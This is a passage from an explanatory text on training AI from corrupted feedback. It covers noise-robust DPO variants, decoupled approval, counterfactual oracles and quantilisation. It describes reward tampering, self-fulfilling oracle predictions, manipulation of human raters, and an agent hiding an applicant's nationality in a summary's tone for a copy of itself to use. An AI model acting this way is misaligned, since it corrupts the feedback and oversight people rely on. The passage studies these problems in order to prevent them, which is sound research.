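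Multiply the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The L̂(l, w) terms cancel, and L̂(w, l) is left with the factor (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. So

L̂(w, l) = [(1 − ε) × L(w, l) − ε × L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Training with this loss is called robust DPO, or rDPO. The loss is unbiased because its average over the random flips equals the clean loss.

Suppose that ε is 0.2 and the model currently puts the better answer ahead by about 1.5. The ordinary loss is then 0.20 on a correct label and 1.71 on a reversed one. The corrected loss is

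- (0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 1.71) / 0.6 = −0.30 on a correct label
- (0.8 × 1.71 − 0.2 × 0.20) / 0.6 = 2.21 on a reversed label

Four labels in five are correct, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.21 = 0.20, the same as the clean loss. Without the correction, the average would be 0.50.

The correction recovers the effect of clean labels on average, but it does not repair any single label. It raises the loss on a reversed label from 1.71 to 2.21, and that label pushes the model harder in the wrong direction. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the correction strengthens the push from every label by the same amount, ε / (1 − 2ε), which is one third in the example. A correct label then pushes with a strength of 0.51 and a reversed one with 1.15. The net push is 0.8 × 0.51 − 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.18, exactly what a clean label would give. In uncorrected DPO, the two kinds of label almost cancel, and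 the model stops learning from the pair.

### The conservative loss

Before rDPO, practitioners used a simpler remedy called conservative DPO, or cDPO, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. Its loss is

(1 − ε) × L(w, l) + ε × L(l, w)

cDPO adds the second term instead of subtracting it, and does not divide the result. In the example, its loss is 0.50 on a correct label and 1.41 on a reversed one, for an average of 0.68. This is further from the clean value of 0.20 than uncorrected DPO's 0.50, because cDPO in effect flips a fifth of the labels a second time. The bias also shrinks the lead the model learns. In the earlier example with a true lead of 2 and a flip rate of 0.1, ignoring the flips gave a lead of 1.4, while cDPO gives about 1.1.

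Chowdhury and colleagues also call the exact noisy likelihood, the formula a Bayesian learner would use if it knew the flip rate, biased. The average of that loss differs from the clean loss but is still lowest at the true lead, so with enough data it gives the right answer. The bias in the conservative loss does more harm because it moves the minimum away from the true lead.

Conservative DPO does have one advantage, a limit on how far a single label can push the model. At a flip rate of 0.1, its loss on a label is lowest at a lead of 2.2, so training never pushes the lead beyond that. The robust loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and only opposing labels on similar pairs keep the lead in check. If a large network can memorise each label separately, the errors no longer cancel. The theory behind rDPO avoids this problem by assuming a limit on the size of the leads.

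Papers do not all use "rDPO" for the same formula. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the conservative loss under that name and describes it as a form of label smoothing.

### What the correction costs in data

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned policy is at most of the order of

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d / n)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of labels. Since the error shrinks with the square root of n, a learner needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to do as well as it would with clean ones. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1, 6 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. If all the noise that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates in HH-RLHF were random flips, the factor would be about 21, and for SHP it would be about 500.

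The guarantee requires a known flip rate below one half and a starting model whose answers cover the relevant features well. It is strongest for models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, as when training changes only the last layer of a network. For a general neural network, part of the bound does not shrink with more labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on IMDb film reviews, where they could control the noise. GPT-2 large, a small language model, continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive reviews. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in reward, then trained on that set.

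| Loss | Mean reward, training directly on labels | Mean reward, training through a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative, 40% flipped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss performed best in both settings. The conservative loss hurt performance when the researchers trained directly on the labels but helped when they trained a reward model first, so its bias does not always outweigh its steadying effect. In direct training, rDPO did as well as training on clean labels, even though in theory it needs 25 times as many pairs with noisy labels. This suggests that 10,000 pairs were far more than this simple task needed.

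The second test used Anthropic's helpful-harmless data (HH-RLHF) without adding any noise. Nobody knew the real flip rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which worked best. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. With GPT-2 large, the improvements were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, respectively.

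### Giving each label its own error term

A single flip rate treats every label alike. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead assume that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R3M, gives each label its own error term δ:

P(label ranks w above l) = σ(r(w) − r(l) + δ)

If δ is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. A large δ lets the learner explain a surprising label without changing the rewards. To stop it from explaining away everything, R3M adds a penalty of λ times the size of δ, which keeps most error terms at exactly zero. The best value for a given label has a simple formula:

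δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (r(w) − r(l)), 0)

Suppose λ is 0.5, which makes the logarithm zero. If the reward model already agrees with a label, δ is 0 and nothing changes. If the reward model scores the labelled winner 3 below the labelled loser, δ becomes 3, and the probability of the label rises from 5% to 50%. The label's influence on the rewards drops from 0.95 to 0.5, so R3M limits the damage from a wrong label but does not remove it.

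Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The errors can follow any pattern, even a deliberate one, as long as each error term stays within a fixed limit. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, object that real datasets do not meet the condition on the number of wrong labels. Raters who get 10% of labels wrong will still get about 10% wrong after labelling ten times as many pairs, so the number of wrong labels grows about as fast as the dataset.

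In experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots in 27 combinations of task, type of error and amount of error, and R3M beat the ordinary loss in all but one. The type of error mattered a great deal. In a running task, reversing the clearest 6% of comparisons left an agent trained with the ordinary loss at 94% of the score it would have had with the true reward. Reversing the clearest 25% left it at 9%, and R3M raised that only to 21%.

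In their first tests on language tasks, the researchers used Llama-2 7B and added no noise, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. It assigned an error term to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude agreed with those labels less often than with the rest, which suggests that many of them were wrong.

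### Filtering out suspect labels

A learner can also discard labels that look wrong. The usual argument is that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so a label that still has a high loss early in training is more likely to be an error.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a filter for robots that learn from comparisons. At each update, the filter checks how probable each label is under the current reward model. It keeps labels that are probable enough, reverses those with a probability below about 0.1%, and ignores the rest. The threshold for keeping a label is lenient at first and tightens over time, because a robot that is still learning keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour, and correct labels on such behaviour can get a low probability.

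Like RE-PO, this kind of filter can fail if the early model is poor. RIME reduces this risk by training the reward model before any labels arrive, on a signal that rewards the robot for exploring.

Cheng and colleagues compared remedies for corrupted labels by reversing 30% of the labels. On a button-pressing task, PEBBLE, the method they built RIME on, succeeded 22% of the time. Adding label smoothing raised this to 28%, dropping a growing share of the highest-loss labels raised it to 74%, and RIME reached 80%. On a hammering task, the success rates were 9%, 4%, 38% and 59%, in the same order. Halving the number of labels cut RIME's success rate at button-pressing to 39%, so filtering did not remove the need for more data.

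In a smaller test with human labelers, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet RIME trained the robot to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels.

Filters do not always help. Bukharin and colleagues tried a simple one that trains a model with DPO, drops the pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only narrowly, and trains again. Its win rate was 62.6% for summaries, about the same as R3M's, but only 55.1% for dialogue, below plain DPO's. It also took twice as much computing. For deliberate attacks, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes trimming the pairs whose reversal would most affect training.

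All of these filters face a limit that Luo and colleagues calculate. Suppose the learner already knows the true reward difference d between two answers, and a label is equally likely to be sound or reversed. The best possible guess about which it is will be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person labelling honestly prefers the lower-reward answer 27% of the time when the two answers' rewards differ by 1, 12% when they differ by 2, and 0.7% when they differ by 5. A filter can therefore find mistakes on clear-cut pairs but not on close ones, where a surprising label may be an honest judgement.

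### What random flips cost language models now

Luo and colleagues ran one of the most direct recent comparisons in October 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 19,852 preference comparisons and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model compared the outputs with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, and a score of 50 means it rated the two equally good.

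| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Both rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate as an input. rDPO recovered most of the loss at a flip rate of 10%, but only about a third at 30%. cDPO did worse than no correction, as expected from the theory.

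The two methods that held up adjust each label separately. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, gives a label full weight if the model's prediction agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. It reduces the weight as the contradiction grows, and can reverse the label. PLC-DPO uses the model's current prediction to estimate whether each pair is correctly labeled, reversed or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses.

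Neither method was good at finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of them, along with 11 to 13% of the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO spread its correction so evenly that flipped pairs received no more than they would have by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels, so much of the benefit must come from something other than catching the added errors. The methods may be correcting mistakes already in the data or preventing the model from fitting surprising labels too closely.

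Estimates of the damage from corrupted labels vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a 10-percentage-point increase in flipped labels can reduce a model's win rate by 30%. In Luo and colleagues' test, it took flipping 30% of the labels to harm DPO that much. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded ratings and found that random errors reduced accuracy gradually, while a systematic shift in the ratings hardly affected it. Under the shift, average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise.

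Noise is a bigger problem for models that learn from automatically checked answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, than for models that learn from human preferences. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise for models trained on checked answers. With half of the data wrong, every improved algorithm it tested scored 3.1 to 7.3% below the basic algorithm trained on clean data, and none beat the basic algorithm trained on the same noisy data by more than 2% on all benchmarks. Corrections that work for preference labels may therefore not work for other kinds of feedback.

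### When nobody knows the flip rate

*Peer Loss Functions* describes the need to know the error rates as the bottleneck in applying these corrections. The helpful-harmless data shows how uncertain the rate can be. R3M flagged 1.2% of its labels, Chowdhury and colleagues got the best results by assuming 10%, and the *Optimal Transport* estimate was about 39%. The figures measure somewhat different things, but a developer could defend using any of them as ε.

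A wrong guess about how many labels were flipped can make the learned preferences less accurate. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues with no flipped labels, the relative error of the learned preferences was 0.16 for DPO and 0.45 for rDPO, which corrected for flips that had not happened.

An agent can sometimes estimate the flip rate, the fraction of labels that are reversed, from the noisy data itself. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) shows how to do this for classifiers when the rate is below one half. The same reasoning applies to preferences. If one answer is correct and the other is gibberish, almost nobody prefers the gibberish, so if 10% of labels favour it, the flip rate is about 10%. This works only if the dataset contains such obvious pairs and the flip rate on them is the same as on the other pairs.

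Other methods don't need the estimate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability. If the model gives one label a probability of 90% and another 37%, their weights at the default setting are about 1.4 and 0.6. With 40% of the helpful-harmless labels flipped, a 2.8-billion-parameter model agreed with 58.8% of test labels after training with Dr. DPO, 57.1% with rDPO and 55.2% with DPO. The paper also reports that Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with no added flips to 61.7% with 40% flipped. Worse labels are unlikely to have caused that improvement, so small differences in these win rates probably mean little.

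The robust loss also works for flip rates above 0.5 if the developer knows the rate, and it needs as much data at a rate of 0.6 as at 0.4. Little helps when the rate is close to 0.5. When *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* added noise to a simulated walking task, every method it tested performed worse as the flip rate approached 0.5, and the advantage of the better method shrank.

### When errors cluster on hard questions

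Real mistakes, unlike random flips, are more likely on some pairs than on others. A rater comparing two long proofs will make more errors than one comparing a polite reply with an insult. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) notes that the guarantees in Natarajan and colleagues' paper and similar work cover only errors that depend on the true label, not on the item.

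Using a single flip rate gives the wrong correction when some pairs have more flipped labels than others. Suppose half of the pairs are easy and have no flips, and the other half are hard and have a flip rate of 0.4. The average rate is 0.2, so the developer uses rDPO with that value. If a share q of a pair's labels favour A, rDPO trains towards a preference of (q − 0.2) / 0.6 for A.

- On an easy pair, people prefer A 95% of the time, and so do the labels. The corrected value is 125%, which is impossible, so training pushes the lead of A up without limit.
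- On a hard pair, people prefer A 75% of the time, but only 55% of the labels favour A. The corrected value is 58%, well short of 75%.

The learner becomes too confident about easy pairs and stays too unsure about hard ones. It still ranks A first in both cases, because neither flip rate is above one half.

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from the length of the two answers, how improbable their wording is under the language model, and how far apart the model's implied rewards are. If the estimated rate is 0.5, the label has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the method reverses it. The results depend on how accurate the estimate is. Evenly split labels could mean that raters were guessing or that the two answers are equally good, and the length of the answers does not distinguish these cases.

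Clustered errors are most harmful when they follow a feature of the answers. In simulations, Luo and colleagues measured errors in the direction of the learned preferences separately from errors in their strength. When labels were flipped at random, rDPO reduced the overall error from 0.63 to 0.41 but had the same error in direction as DPO. Random flips mainly make preferences look weaker than they are, and the correction restores their strength. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error in direction rose from 0.38 to 0.59 for both methods. The best method reduced it only to 0.57, while a learner with the correct labels had an error of 0.15.

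### When disagreement is not an error

Treating corrupted labels as noise does not account for honest differences between people or situations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a cautious answer, which people may prefer when safety is at stake but dislike in casual conversation. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias and ambiguous context among the causes of incorrect labels, alongside lack of training.

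Suppose 80% of users prefer short answers, 20% prefer detailed ones, and every label is honest. DPO learns an 80% preference for short answers. If a developer mistakes the minority's labels for flipped ones and uses rDPO with ε = 0.2, the corrected preference for short answers becomes (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 100%, which erases the minority's preference. A filter that drops surprising labels would have a similar effect and make the remaining data look cleaner.

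Accuracy on held-out labels doesn't reliably show whether a model is ignoring minority preferences, because a model that always follows the majority can still agree with 80% of the labels. A developer could instead ask the same raters to label some pairs again. Random mistakes seldom repeat, but a rater who wants detailed answers will usually choose them again. If the same disagreements persist, the developer can train the model on who is asking and in what context, so that it can learn different users' preferences from labels that looked like noise.

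## Separating feedback from the action that might corrupt it

Random flips average out, but corruption that an agent causes by its own actions does not. The house robot's sensor always overstates the reward for being in the shower, so taking more readings doesn't correct the error. A CR agent avoids this trap only if its designer anticipated the fault.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) separates the action an agent takes from the action it asks for feedback on. The agent chooses the two independently, so if the action it takes inflates the feedback, the inflated score goes to whichever action it asked about. Under one assumption about the corruption, this removes the incentive to tamper, and nobody has to know which scores are false or how common they are.

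### Judging actions instead of results

The method builds on approval-directed agents, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer rates the action, not its results, so the agent gains nothing from a plan whose merits the overseer cannot see. This also limits what the agent can achieve, since in chess it would pass over a strong move that the overseer mistook for a blunder.

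Nobody has time to rate every action. The Arbital essay *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a system that carries out 99% of its proposed actions without a score. In the other 1% of cases, a second learner may challenge the proposal, and a human operator then scores both proposals. Only these scores affect training, so each learner chooses as if its proposal will be scored. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the system should pick the cases to label at random, after the learner has made its decision, so that the learner cannot predict which decisions somebody will check and behave well only on those.

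### Counterfactual oracles

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies a similar separation to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Suppose investors ask an oracle to predict a company's profit, which would be 6 if the oracle stayed silent. Once investors read the prediction, the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. A prediction of 6 is then wrong because it leads to a profit of 7.8, while a prediction of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5. If the oracle is rewarded for matching the actual profit, it will learn to say 10.5, which causes the result it was supposed to forecast.

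In a counterfactual oracle, the system hides a small random share of the answers from everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event. An automatic process waits for the real outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before anyone reads what it said. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's prediction. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when the oracle reports its honest expectation. The negative of the squared error is one example.

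The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so its best prediction is the expected value of F given that the answer is erased. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it cannot affect F. For the company above, the oracle predicts 6.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies whose profits followed the 70% and 60% rule. Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because publishing a prediction changed the profits. Whether this matters depends on the question. Someone who asks about dangers in order to prevent them wants to know what would happen without the warning, but an investor may want to know the profit the company will actually make.

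The design fails if another answer takes the place of the hidden one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. In a discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a commenter points out that this could happen by accident if several groups build oracles and erase answers at different times. Suppose two firms each build an oracle for the company above and erase answers at different times. When the first firm hides its prediction, investors still read the second firm's, so the first oracle learns to predict 4.2 plus 0.6 times the second's prediction. The second oracle likewise learns to predict 4.2 plus 0.6 times the first's. Both rules hold only if each oracle predicts 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling answer again, even though neither oracle trained on a prediction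 of its own that people had read.

Another commenter, Alex Turner, objects that the scoring process is a physical system, which a capable oracle might influence. Storing the answer in isolation and comparing it with an independently produced label makes this harder but does not rule it out. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning.

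### Adding queries to the model

To apply the same idea to agents that act, researchers need a model in which the agent can ask about something other than what it is doing. A CRMDP has no place for questions, because the reward always concerns the state the agent is in. Kumar and colleagues therefore introduced the corrupt feedback MDP, or CFMDP. At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and sends a query k. The person's true feedback is

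d = δ(s, k)

where δ is a feedback function that the agent's designer chooses. Meanwhile, the action moves the world to a new state s′, and the agent receives

observed feedback = c(s′, k, d)

where c is the corruption function. The agent can influence the corruption because its action helps determine s′. It never sees the true reward, which researchers use only to judge how well it did.

The feedback could be a reward, a demonstration or another signal, but Uesato and colleagues use approval. The query names an action, and the feedback is a score for taking that action in the current state. The scores only have to rank the actions correctly. Unlike a reward, approval covers long-term consequences. An assistant that backs up its user's files may earn no immediate reward, but a user who understands backups will approve. The agent can therefore optimise myopically, choosing the action with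 the highest approval now without adding up the scores it expects later.

Uesato and colleagues then restrict the corruption to the form

c(s, k, d) = d + c_s

Here s is the state in which the feedback arrives, and c_s is a fixed offset for that state. This is called additive query-independent corruption. An example is a button that adds 10 points to every score. The agent can choose whether to press it, but once pressed, it raises the scores of good and bad actions by the same amount.

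### Acting on one choice and learning from another

One way to stop an action from corrupting its own score is to have a person score the proposed action before the agent takes it. This works but is impractical, because the agent has to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect and lets the person answer later.

The simpler of its two algorithms is decoupled approval policy gradients, or DA-PG. A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π so that high-scoring actions become more probable. Each step of DA-PG goes as follows:

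1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy, then separately draws a query action k from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, and the world moves to s′.
4. It receives the observed score for k, which is δ(s, k) + c_s′.
5. It changes its parameters by α × (observed score) × ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more probable. The action the agent took does not appear in the update. If the agent always set k equal to a, this would be ordinary policy gradient training on approval.

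Suppose an agent can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever score comes next. The observed scores are then

| Action taken | Score if the query is about working | Score if the query is about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary training, the agent always asks about the action it has just taken, so it sees only the 1 for working and the 10 for tampering, and it learns to tamper. With independent queries and a policy that picks each action half the time, all four combinations of action and query are equally common. Queries about working then score 6 on average, and queries about tampering score 5. Both averages include the same 5 points of corruption, so they still differ by the true amount, 1.

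To see the effect on training, let p be the probability of tampering, and suppose that p = σ(z) for a single parameter z. At p = 0.5, the gradient term is +0.5 for a query about tampering and −0.5 for a query about working. The average update to z is

- with clean approval, (0 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5)) / 2 = −0.25
- in ordinary training with corruption, (10 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5)) / 2 = +2.25
- in DA-PG with corruption, (5 × 0.5 + 6 × (−0.5)) / 2 = −0.25

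DA-PG makes tampering less probable at exactly the rate that clean feedback would. If tampering added 10,000 instead of 10, ordinary training would push the agent towards it much harder, but the average update in DA-PG would still be −0.25.

### Why the offset disappears

The proof works for any number of actions. The average update in DA-PG, leaving out the step size, is

E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) × ∇ log π(k | s)]

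which splits into

E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′ × ∇ log π(k | s)]

The first term is the update from clean approval. In the second, c_s′ depends on the action taken and the gradient depends on the query. The agent drew these independently, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The gradient of log π(k | s) is ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s). Averaging over queries multiplies this by π(k | s), which leaves the sum of ∇π(k | s) over all actions. The probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is zero and the second term vanishes, whatever the size of the offset. In ordinary training the query and the action are the same, so the product does not split into separate averages and the offset stays.

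As with the robust loss for flipped labels, the correction holds only on average. In the example, a single DA-PG update can be −0.5, 0, −5.5 or +5, depending on which actions the agent takes and asks about. With clean approval, it would be −0.5 or 0. The average is the same, but the corrupted updates vary so much more that the agent needs about 220 times as many to estimate it equally well.

DA-PG also has the limits of policy gradient methods. With a neural network, even clean approval does not guarantee that training finds the best policy. Uesato and colleagues prove a stronger result for policies that mix two fixed strategies, as in the example, where the average update never lowers expected approval. They also randomly generated 1,000 small CFMDPs, each with 10 states, 4 actions and offsets larger than the rewards. In every one, DA-PG earned more than 80% of the true reward of the policy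 that supplied the approval scores, while the same algorithm without decoupling did so in 35% of them.

### How Q-learning can still learn to tamper

The second algorithm, DA-QL, adapts Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, k) of the score for each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After a query, DA-QL moves the estimate for that query towards the observed score:

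new Q(s, k) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, k) + α × observed score

Drawing the query independently is not enough here, because the policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent is likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so the two draws are correlated over training even though they are independent at each step.

Suppose the agent in the example tampers 90% of the time in one phase of training and 10% in another phase of equal length. In each phase, it queries as often as it tampers.

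| Phase | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers 90% of the time | 10 | 9 |
| Tampers 10% of the time | 2 | 1 |

Working scores 1 point more than tampering in each phase. But 90% of the queries about tampering come from the first phase, where all scores are high, and 90% of the queries about working come from the second, where all scores are low. Over both phases, tampering averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 and working averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent concludes that tampering is better. Statisticians call this confounding. The policy influences both the action and the query, which makes the two look related.

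Uesato and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation with these payoffs. The estimate for working kept climbing while the agent tampered, and as soon as it overtook the estimate for tampering, the agent switched to working. The extra 10 points then disappeared, and the estimate for working fell sharply, putting tampering ahead again.

They fix this with an importance-sampling correction, which makes the step size larger for queries that the agent rarely asks:

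α = α₀ / (M(s) × π(k | s))

Here α₀ is a constant, M(s) is the number of visits to the state so far, and π(k | s) is the probability of the query. A query with probability 10% gets a step nine times as large as one with probability 90%, which compensates for occurring a ninth as often. Both phases then count equally for both actions. The average is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 for working and (9 + 1) / 2 = 5 for tampering, the same as under the 50/50 policy. DA-PG doesn't need this correction because its gradient term already divides by the probability of the query.

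Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the difference between any two estimates converges to the true difference in approval, so the agent ends up ranking the actions correctly. They ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. The corrected algorithm chose to work more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and the version without decoupling never did. The uncorrected version does better if the agent seldom tampers at first, because the agent receives an inflated score for tampering only when it tampers and asks about tampering in the same step.

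### When tampering inflates only its own score

All these guarantees require the offset to be the same for every query. If an assistant puts its user in a good mood, the user may rate everything more highly, which roughly fits this assumption. But if the assistant persuades its user that addictive games are good for them, only the ratings for suggesting games go up. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the score for queries about itself, and they consider their assumption too strong for many real situations.

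Suppose that tampering in the example still adds 10, but only to queries about tampering. A query about working now always scores 1. A query about tampering scores 10 if the agent has just tampered and 0 otherwise, which averages 10p. Training therefore compares

1 for working with 10p for tampering

and reinforces tampering once p exceeds 0.1. An agent that tampers 5% of the time sees 1 against 0.5 and learns to tamper less. One that tampers 20% of the time sees 1 against 2 and learns to tamper more, which raises the score further. A bonus of 100 would lower the threshold to 1%, a rate that an agent could exceed just by trying actions at random.

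Decoupling still helps in this case, since ordinary training would compare 1 with 10 however rarely the agent tampered. But the result now depends on where training begins and how large the bonus is. Uesato and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that the method may keep working if self-aggrandizing actions are improbable enough at every step. They suspect this is true of their REALab simulations, where the assumption does not hold. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of this research online, one reader was nervous about relying on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is. The threshold shows why this is a concern, since the designer no longer has to list the ways of tampering but still has to be right about the form the corruption takes.

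### When the approval is wrong

Decoupled approval protects the person's judgement from interference but does not improve it. If the person mistakenly gives tampering a true approval of 2, perhaps because its effects look like good work, the average scores at p = 0.5 become 6 for working and 7 for tampering. The corruption still cancels, but the agent learns the person's mistaken preference for tampering. Uesato and colleagues assume that approval is accurate. Their supervisor need not recognise or punish tampering, but must not prefer it to useful work.

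A later, related method has the same dependence. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also combines approval with short-sighted optimisation, and describes decoupled approval as similar but with stronger assumptions. It notes that its agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its proposals would help the rater, but could also make this manipulation more likely.

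In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced exact approval with a learned approximation in a block-pushing game where the agent can cheat by blocking a camera. The best learned version never cheated in the test, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. Heath attributes the gap to too little training. The learned versions had at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the result is weak evidence about how much damage an imperfect approver does.

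### The cost of judging actions that nobody took

A user can usually tell whether an assistant's last email was good. Scoring an email the assistant might have sent instead requires imagining how the recipient would have reacted. Decoupled approval constantly requires this kind of judgement, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it may be harder to give. They avoided the difficulty in their experiments by using a trained network as the supervisor.

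A supervisor who cannot predict what an action would do may want to run it and see, but this can bring the problem back. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the results of letting a fixed copy of the agent finish the task. In a loan-approval task, the agent then learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and the copy used it to make the decisions that scored well. The supervisor therefore has to base approval on whether the action looks sensible before it is run.

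Judging an action in advance also means predicting what the agent will do next. A narrow mountain road may be the best route for an expert driver but the worst for a beginner. If the supervisor approves of the road because an expert could manage it, a clumsy agent will learn to take it. The supervisor should therefore score actions based on the agent's current abilities and adjust the scores as the agent improves, though Uesato and colleagues say people may find this unnatural.

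Larger actions are easier to score. Few people could say whether a robot should apply slightly more current to one motor, but most could say whether it should go to the kitchen. However, a single large action can contain a sequence of smaller ones, including some that tamper with the feedback, so larger actions also make decoupling more necessary.

The number of judgements needed is another obstacle. Agents in the main experiments trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those methods asked about actions the agent had actually taken. The method's advantages are that it fits into standard training and does not need well-calibrated uncertainty, which inferring the true reward requires and neural networks struggle to provide.

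### How tampering comes to resemble noise

Independence also helps with some corruption that does not add a fixed offset. Suppose tampering overwrites the next score with 10, whatever the query was. With probability p, both queries score 10. Otherwise, working scores 1 and tampering scores 0. The average difference between them is 1 − p. At p = 0.5, working averages 5.5 and tampering averages 5, so the agent still learns to work, but more slowly. If tampering overwrites every later score as well, the agent receives no further information about what the person wants. It has no reason to prefer tampering, but it cannot learn to stop either.

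If tampering instead reverses the sign of the next score, the average score is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p for queries about working and 0 for queries about tampering. The agent learns to work if it tampers less than half of the time, learns nothing at exactly half, and learns to tamper above that. Random label flips at rate ε similarly multiply a preference by 1 − 2ε.

In ordinary training, the corruption would depend on the action being judged, and the agent would treat it as evidence for that action. Independent queries remove this dependence. The agent may tamper just as often at first, but the false scores now affect every query at the same rate, so they behave like noise. Self-aggrandizing actions make the corruption depend again on what the agent is asking about.

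## Optimising less when some rewards may be corrupt

Decoupled feedback requires somebody to judge actions that the agent did not take. The house robot may have only its own reward sensor, which gives high readings in the shower and in several other places. It may have no way to tell which readings are false, but it can still avoid relying entirely on the highest one.

Jessica Taylor proposed this approach in 2016 and called it quantilisation. A quantilising agent picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best one. In Taylor's version, the agent chooses among actions. Everitt and colleagues adapted it to CRMDPs, where the agent chooses among states.

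### How a quantilising agent chooses

The designer sets a threshold δ between 0 and 1. The agent then does the following:

1. It moves around at random until it has visited every state at least once.
2. It lists the states whose observed reward is at least δ.
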